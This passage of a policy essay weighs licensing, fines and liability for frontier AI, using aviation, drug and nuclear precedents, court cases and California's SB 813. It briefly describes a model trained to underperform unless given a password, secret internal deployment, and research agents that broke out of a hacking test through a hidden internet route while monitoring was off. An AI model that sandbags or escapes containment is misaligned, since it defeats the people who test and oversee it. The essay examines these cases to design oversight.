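*Certified Safe* grades twelve practical problems with its own design and calls five "deep", meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work. Two of the five concern testing. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model could cause harm, or reliable tests for all the known dangers. Aviation agencies built up their requirements over decades of accidents, but an AI authority would have to write its first list with very little experience of large-scale harm.

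Applicants may also cheat. Volkswagen put software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth in 2015 when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them. A developer could similarly train a model to behave like a less capable one unless it receives a password, or get approval for one model and then sell another.

Aviation provides evidence both for and against licensing. *Certified Safe*, published in 2024, counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but neither aircraft had a design fault. The 737 MAX is a bigger problem for the case for licensing. Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the aircraft from one safety requirement and concealed what it knew about an unsafe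 system. The FAA approved the design, and two crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion.

The best reply to fears of cheating is that a developer that deceived the licensing authority would soon need its trust again, because a frontier model falls behind within about a year. *Certified Safe* suggests that this makes evasion less attractive in AI than in aviation, where a manufacturer seldom needs approval for a completely new design. The reply is less convincing when a developer believes its next model will be so valuable that later approvals won't matter.

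Testing also needs skilled staff. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, about ten times as many as the EU's AI Office. Only about 5 per cent of Americans with doctorates in AI work for the government, and a licensing authority would have to compete for examiners with the developers it licensed.

### Delay and the advantage of large companies

Drug regulation offers the best evidence on how much approval requirements reduce innovation. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and about 16 afterwards, and he blamed the law for the decline. His critics pointed out that the number had started falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Some of the missing drugs were also no better than existing ones. The law probably did reduce innovation, though by less than the full drop from 40 to 16.

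Regulators can speed up review without making it useless. The FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Much of the improvement followed a 1992 law that let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe.

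Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. An AI authority with 45 days to test a model might likewise approve unsafe models as its deadline approached. Hiring more examiners seems a safer way to speed up reviews than shortening the deadline.

An eleven-month wait would be far too long for a frontier developer. At $10 million a day, it would cost the invented company over $3 billion, and the model would be nearly out of date. But tests on software take much less time than trials on patients, and the *Certified Safe* design saves more time by planning the tests during training and checking results as they arrive. *Certified Safe* still rates delay as a deep problem, partly because American developers might lose their lead over Chinese ones.

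Nuclear licensing shows how the cost of applying can protect established companies. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission took from 2017 to 2023 to complete the certification. Few start-ups could afford that process. Larger and older companies may also get quicker decisions because officials already know them, or may lobby for rules that suit them.

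*Certified Safe* treats this as a minor problem because only companies able to spend huge sums on training would need a licence, and the government could subsidise newcomers. That was a reasonable answer in 2024, but as training becomes cheaper, a fixed licensing threshold will cover companies that cannot pay for a long application. An AI authority might also find it hard to refuse licences to a handful of developers if their fees supplied half its budget. Fees supplied $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024.

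### Work that moves abroad or stays inside

A developer could avoid a licence to train by training in another country, but a licence to sell would be harder to avoid because the law would apply to anyone who wanted American customers, just as the EU's rules apply to American companies. Training a frontier model also requires enormous data centres, which a government can locate. The risk that developers will move abroad to avoid the rules is greater in the long run, if other countries deliberately attract them with looser ones.

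The more serious problem is that a developer may use its model internally without releasing it. A licence that covers only release makes internal use more attractive by comparison, since the company can immediately use an unapproved model for its own research and software. If that use were worth $4 million a day to the hypothetical developer, being refused a licence would cost it $6 million a day instead of $10 million, and it would have less reason to install the safeguard.

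Extending the licence to internal use would close this gap in law, but an engineer could still copy a finished model and run it on the company's own machines without any customer noticing. *Certified Safe* rates secret deployment as another deep problem. It recommends hardware that records how a company uses its chips, and protection and rewards for employees who report violations. Inspectors based at the company would also help, which is another reason to supervise developers as well as license their models.

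### Would a licence have prevented the Hugging Face attack?

A release licence would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI would not have applied for one for the research model behind most of the attack. The break-in also happened during a test of the agents' hacking abilities, which is the kind of test a licensing authority would demand. A badly designed licensing law could therefore lead to more of these dangerous tests without making them safer.

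GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and would have needed approval. Under the *Certified Safe* design, that approval would have listed the safeguards OpenAI had to use, and running Sol with reduced safeguards could have broken the approval's conditions. But an authority would probably have allowed an exception for testing, because examiners need to see what a model can do with weak safeguards.

Requiring permission to train would have had a better chance than requiring approval before release. OpenAI would have had to describe its safeguards for early tests before training the research model, and the agency could have insisted on monitoring software and a properly isolated network. An inspector with a checklist could have noticed that OpenAI had left its monitoring off, though the hidden route to the internet would have been harder to find.

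Supervision of the whole company would have suited this case best. A supervisor with access to OpenAI's internal reports from late May and early July could have ordered the company to stop testing agents until it had explained the message board. But someone at the agency would have had to read the reports within days and recognise their importance, which OpenAI's own experts had failed to do.

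## Using fines, liability and licensing together

Governments rarely have to choose just one instrument. American courts hear negligence claims whether or not a regulator exists, and the EU combines fines with product liability. A second instrument can make up for the weaknesses of the first, but it can also make the first less effective, most obviously when a law protects companies from lawsuits if they follow its rules.

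### How the incentives add up

The safeguard in the running example costs the developer $200 million a year. Because the developer can lose no more than its $100 billion in assets, the safeguard reduces its expected damages by only $100 million a year. A fine therefore has to add an expected penalty of $100 million a year for going without the safeguard. At the EU maximum of $900 million, an 11 per cent chance of punishment is enough, which is half the chance needed if the developer faced only the fine.

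The next table repeats the calculation for smaller fines, using the fractions of the legal maximum that EU authorities imposed in earlier cases.

| Fine | Chance needed without lawsuits | Chance needed with lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| $900m (the maximum) | 22% | 11% |
| $400m (as in the Android case) | 50% | 25% |
| $250m (as in Meta's GDPR case) | 80% | 40% |
| $27m (as in Google's DMA case) | Never enough | Never enough |

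These figures assume that victims always sue. If they sue half the time, lawsuits supply only $50 million of the incentive, and the maximum fine needs a 17 per cent chance of being imposed.

A licence can also help, even if the authority's test is poor. Under the weak test in the licensing example, the developer was $80 million better off without the safeguard. The prospect of damages cuts that advantage to $10 million, because the developer would have a 70 per cent chance of getting its unsafe model approved and would then face an extra $100 million in expected damages. A less than 2 per cent chance of the maximum fine would then be enough to make the safeguard worthwhile, though none of the three measures would be enough alone.

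But this works only if the regulator is willing to fine a developer whose model the authority approved, and courts do not treat that approval as proof of care.

### How strict a rule should be when victims can also sue

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson asked in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) whether lawsuits and safety rules are substitutes or complements. They assumed that courts apply negligence law and that companies are unsure how much care a court will demand. A company may take too much care if a little extra would put it safely past any standard a court might apply, and too little if courts might demand almost anything, because extra care then gives little protection. A safety rule can correct the second problem by setting a minimum. They found that a regulator should set this minimum below the level of care it wants, because the threat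 of lawsuits also leads companies to take more care.

Shavell had reached a similar result by assuming instead that regulators cannot tell how dangerous each company is. In that case, a moderate rule restrains the companies that lawsuits would not deter, and liability leads the most dangerous companies to do more than the rule requires.

Patrick Schmitz's *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000) argues for using both because companies differ in wealth. Liability works well for companies that could pay damages, but regulation is needed for those that could not. This argument applies to an accident that does $20 billion of damage, which Alphabet could pay for and a new laboratory could not. It applies less well to a $500 billion disaster, because hardly any developer could pay for one.

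The advice to set a moderate rule has the same limit. A regulator can rely on the courts to secure some of the care it wants only where companies fear liability enough to take that care. For the largest harms, the rule itself should require nearly all of it.

### Should lawsuits or rules come first?

Two 2024 articles on the legal site Lawfare supported using both liability and regulation for frontier AI, but disagreed over which should be the main instrument. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, wanted lawsuits to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied that liability should be the main instrument, with others used where it falls short.

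The best premise in the case for regulation is that the threat of a lawsuit is limited by what a company has to lose. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that liability deters a company according to its own estimate of the risk. The companies most eager to release a model may be those that wrongly think it safest, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize. A rule would still apply to those companies, even if they believed their model was safe.

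Weil's best premise is that nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A regulator can require only precautions that already exist, while a developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for new ones. Weil therefore rejects the capped liability used for nuclear power. He argues that engineers know how to run a reactor safely, and that a cap for AI developers would leave the public bearing the risk of a disaster.

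Some of the dispute is about facts:

- *Who can judge the risk better?* Weil thinks a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it can see how a system failed before it estimates the danger. His opponents doubt that judges and juries have the technical knowledge, and point out that many of the experts who could advise them have close ties to the developers.
- *Will developers adopt obvious precautions without a rule?* Weil considers this very likely if they expect to pay for the harm. His opponents expect some to fall short, and competition to spread the bad habits.
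- *Will smaller accidents come before a catastrophe?* Weil's plan for punitive damages depends on them, and he sees no strong reason to think they will be rare.

The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support. It was the kind of limited accident that Weil's plan depends on, but it also closely resembled his opponents' example of a model writing a computer worm that escapes during a test. OpenAI had not turned on monitoring software it already owned, a precaution that a rule could easily have required, and the victim did not sue. Weil could fairly answer that OpenAI faced ordinary negligence law, not the strict liability and punitive damages he proposes.

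Liability and regulation can both be too slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts can take years to decide a case and that most claims settle without setting a precedent. Weil wants legislatures to state the liability rules in advance, but his plan, like regulation, would then have to wait for them to act.

Both sides accept that lawsuits cannot address harms such as election interference, which cause no injury a court can readily compensate. Weil also concedes that direct regulation may be necessary for openly published models and to protect models from foreign governments' hackers.

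### When breaking a rule helps the victim

A safety rule can make a lawsuit easier to win. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Under California's evidence code, such a breach creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. The claimant must still show that the breach caused the injury. Under the EU's new product liability rules, the breach of a mandatory safety requirement can similarly lead a court to presume that a product is defective.

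Even a small penalty is more threatening when the same violation can support a victim's lawsuit. A developer that breaks its published safety framework risks a $1 million penalty in California, but the breach might also help a victim win $100 million. This could be harder for victims of smaller harms, because California's law aims at catastrophes and a court might decide that it was never meant to protect a company from a modest break-in. The victim could still use the breach as ordinary evidence of carelessness.

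A regulator's decision can also spare a claimant much of the investigation. In American federal courts, the findings of an official investigation are generally admissible in a civil case unless they seem untrustworthy. European competition law goes further, because a national court hearing a damages claim cannot contradict a European Commission finding that a company broke the rules. The AI Act has no such provision, so a court would have more freedom to decide how much weight to give a Commission finding about a model.

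The prospect of later lawsuits gives a developer a reason to fight a small fine, or to settle before the regulator reaches a finding. Suppose a finding would add $300 million to the damages a developer expects to pay. The developer would do better to offer the Commission a safeguard costing $200 million than to risk the finding, even if the fine were trivial. The public would get the safeguard sooner, but victims would have no finding to use as evidence in their lawsuits.

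US federal law protects aviation accident investigators from this conflict. It bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, although they can use its investigators' factual records. The board can then look for causes without deciding who should pay. An agency investigating AI accidents could work the same way, while a separate regulator handled the fines.

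### When following a rule protects the developer

Following regulations usually helps a developer in a liability case but does not guarantee that it will win. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. A company that meets every regulatory requirement but omits a precaution that all its competitors take can still be found liable.

A legislature can give compliance more weight by making it a full or partial defence. A full defence would block the claim, while a partial one might block only punitive damages, as it does in New Jersey and Ohio for many FDA-approved drugs, or make the claimant's case harder to prove.

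In American medical law, whether regulatory approval protects a manufacturer from liability depends heavily on the statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state claims over a medical device that has passed the FDA's most thorough review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a woman who had lost an arm to a drug injection keep her award, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. The device statute expressly displaces conflicting state requirements, and the drug statute has no such clause for prescription drugs.

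A full defence would undo much of the gain from combining instruments. In the licensing example, the developer would no longer expect to pay damages, so leaving out the safeguard would again save it $80 million. To deter this, the chance of the maximum fine would have to rise from under 2 per cent to about 13 per cent. A full defence is therefore safest where the authority has a good test, but nobody yet has one for many of the dangers of frontier models.

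### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, offers developers legal protection if they accept private supervision. Under his plan:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that set safety standards and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose to join one, which audits it every year.
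3. If the developer meets the standards, nobody can sue it in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. He argues that victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and that intelligence has even more uses than a phone line. He also expects lawyers to pursue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if it had little to do with the accident. Judges and juries with no expertise would then write the first safety standards,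 in whatever order cases reached them.

The telephone comparison has a weakness, which is that a phone company cannot readily tell which calls are fraudulent, while a developer that runs its own model can often detect dangerous requests. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit use among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility.

Ball's protection would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because no customer misused a model. He says few people would dispute that a developer is liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. The trade concerns misuse by customers, such as using a model to attack a hospital.

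The running example shows what the trade could achieve if the $500 billion harm came from misuse. With neither certification nor the safeguard, the developer expects to pay $200 million a year in damages. Without the trade, adding the safeguard would leave the developer $100 million worse off. If a private body required the safeguard and certification ended all liability, the developer would pay $200 million for the safeguard and nothing in damages. Before audit fees, this would cost the same as having neither, and even a small chance of a fine would make certification the better choice.

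The same protection would discourage any further improvement. Suppose a researcher then discovers an extra precaution that costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. Before subtracting that cost, society would gain $250 million a year. A developer that still faced lawsuits would adopt the precaution because it would save $50 million in expected damages, but a certified developer would save nothing until its private body added the precaution to the standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this kind of conditional protection could stop safety practices from improving while the field is still young.

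Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost and methods, but they might also compete by being lenient, since developers could choose whom to hire. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a field experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Pollution auditors whom factories had chosen and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Private auditing can therefore work, but its reliability depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor.

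### What became of the trade in California

California considered an even more generous version of this trade. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill's first version gave a complete defence, except for intentional misconduct, against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified the model. Unlike Ball's plan, it covered more than misuse and protected even reckless companies. It also protected businesses that used the model. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there.

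The committee imagined a taxi company that noticed serious faults in a certified self-driving system but kept its cars on the road, where one killed a pedestrian. Under the bill, the victim's family could not have sued the company or the developer. The committee also feared that companies would avoid looking for dangers so that nobody could later show they had acted intentionally. Consumer lawyers, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet all opposed the bill. The Chamber and TechNet objected to its vague criteria and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

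In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could rebut this presumption with evidence. By June 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a bill about standards for auditors and lists an amendment on what an audit would mean in court.

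The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which contains no immunity and no presumption in the developer's favour. Under section 8898.4, an audit of an AI system to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a suit over harm from that system. A developer can therefore show the audit to a jury, but the jury can still find the developer careless. The section also provides that failing to meet one of these standards does not create liability by itself.

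The act does not require developers to hire an auditor. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for recognising expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. These organisations may accept payment from the companies they assess if it is at market rates and does not depend on the result. These conditions bar a developer from paying extra for a favourable result, but it can still choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

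A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from January 2029 they must register with the state before selling audits the law covers. They must avoid conflicts of interest, and the state can remove those who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. The official summary of the law mentions no protection for developers from lawsuits.

California kept voluntary audits but dropped the reward meant to encourage developers to seek them. Some developers may still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers, or to use as evidence that they took care. Dropping the reward avoided the risk that a certificate granted too easily would leave victims with no legal claim, but developers with something to hide can still decline to be audited.

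Under an Ohio bill described in Maisva's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026), a defendant would be presumed not liable if a licensed body had verified the model for the risk that caused the injury. To overcome this presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The evidence would have to show that the defendant caused the injury through a listed kind of misconduct, such as recklessness, misleading the verifier or ignoring a correction the verifier had ordered; ordinary carelessness is not on the list. The bill partly offsets this protection by requiring the state to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved causes a material harm of the type it was licensed to prevent, although the attorney general may first let the verifier correct the problem. The bill was still in committee in May 2026, according to the Ohio House.

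### Paying twice for the same conduct

A developer could owe a fine, damages and several state penalties for a single accident. These overlapping penalties do little harm if the rule is clear and the precaution it requires is worth the cost, because the developer can avoid most of them by complying. They do more harm if the rule is vague or the regulator makes mistakes. Suppose a useful model brings in $40 million a year and causes $30 million of harm despite all reasonable care. Under strict liability, its developer pays for the harm and keeps $10 million. If the developer also expects to pay $15 million a year in mistaken fines, it will withdraw the model, although society would be better off keeping it.

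The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and a large administrative fine can count as punishment. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the Court of Justice nevertheless accepted that two authorities may act on the same conduct if their laws have different aims, they coordinate, and the combined penalties are proportionate. If an AI agent leaked personal data, its developer might therefore face fines under both the AI Act and data protection law. Article 99 of the AI Act requires national authorities to consider fines already imposed for the same activity. Article 101, which governs fines on model developers, has no such requirement but still requires fines to be proportionate. Neither article reduces what victims can claim, because damages compensate them for a loss.

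In the United States, a small statutory penalty can make a large punitive damages award harder to defend. Since *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court has told judges reviewing punitive damages to compare them with the civil penalties for similar conduct. A developer facing one of Weil's multi-billion-dollar awards could point out that California's maximum penalty for breaking its frontier AI law is $1 million.
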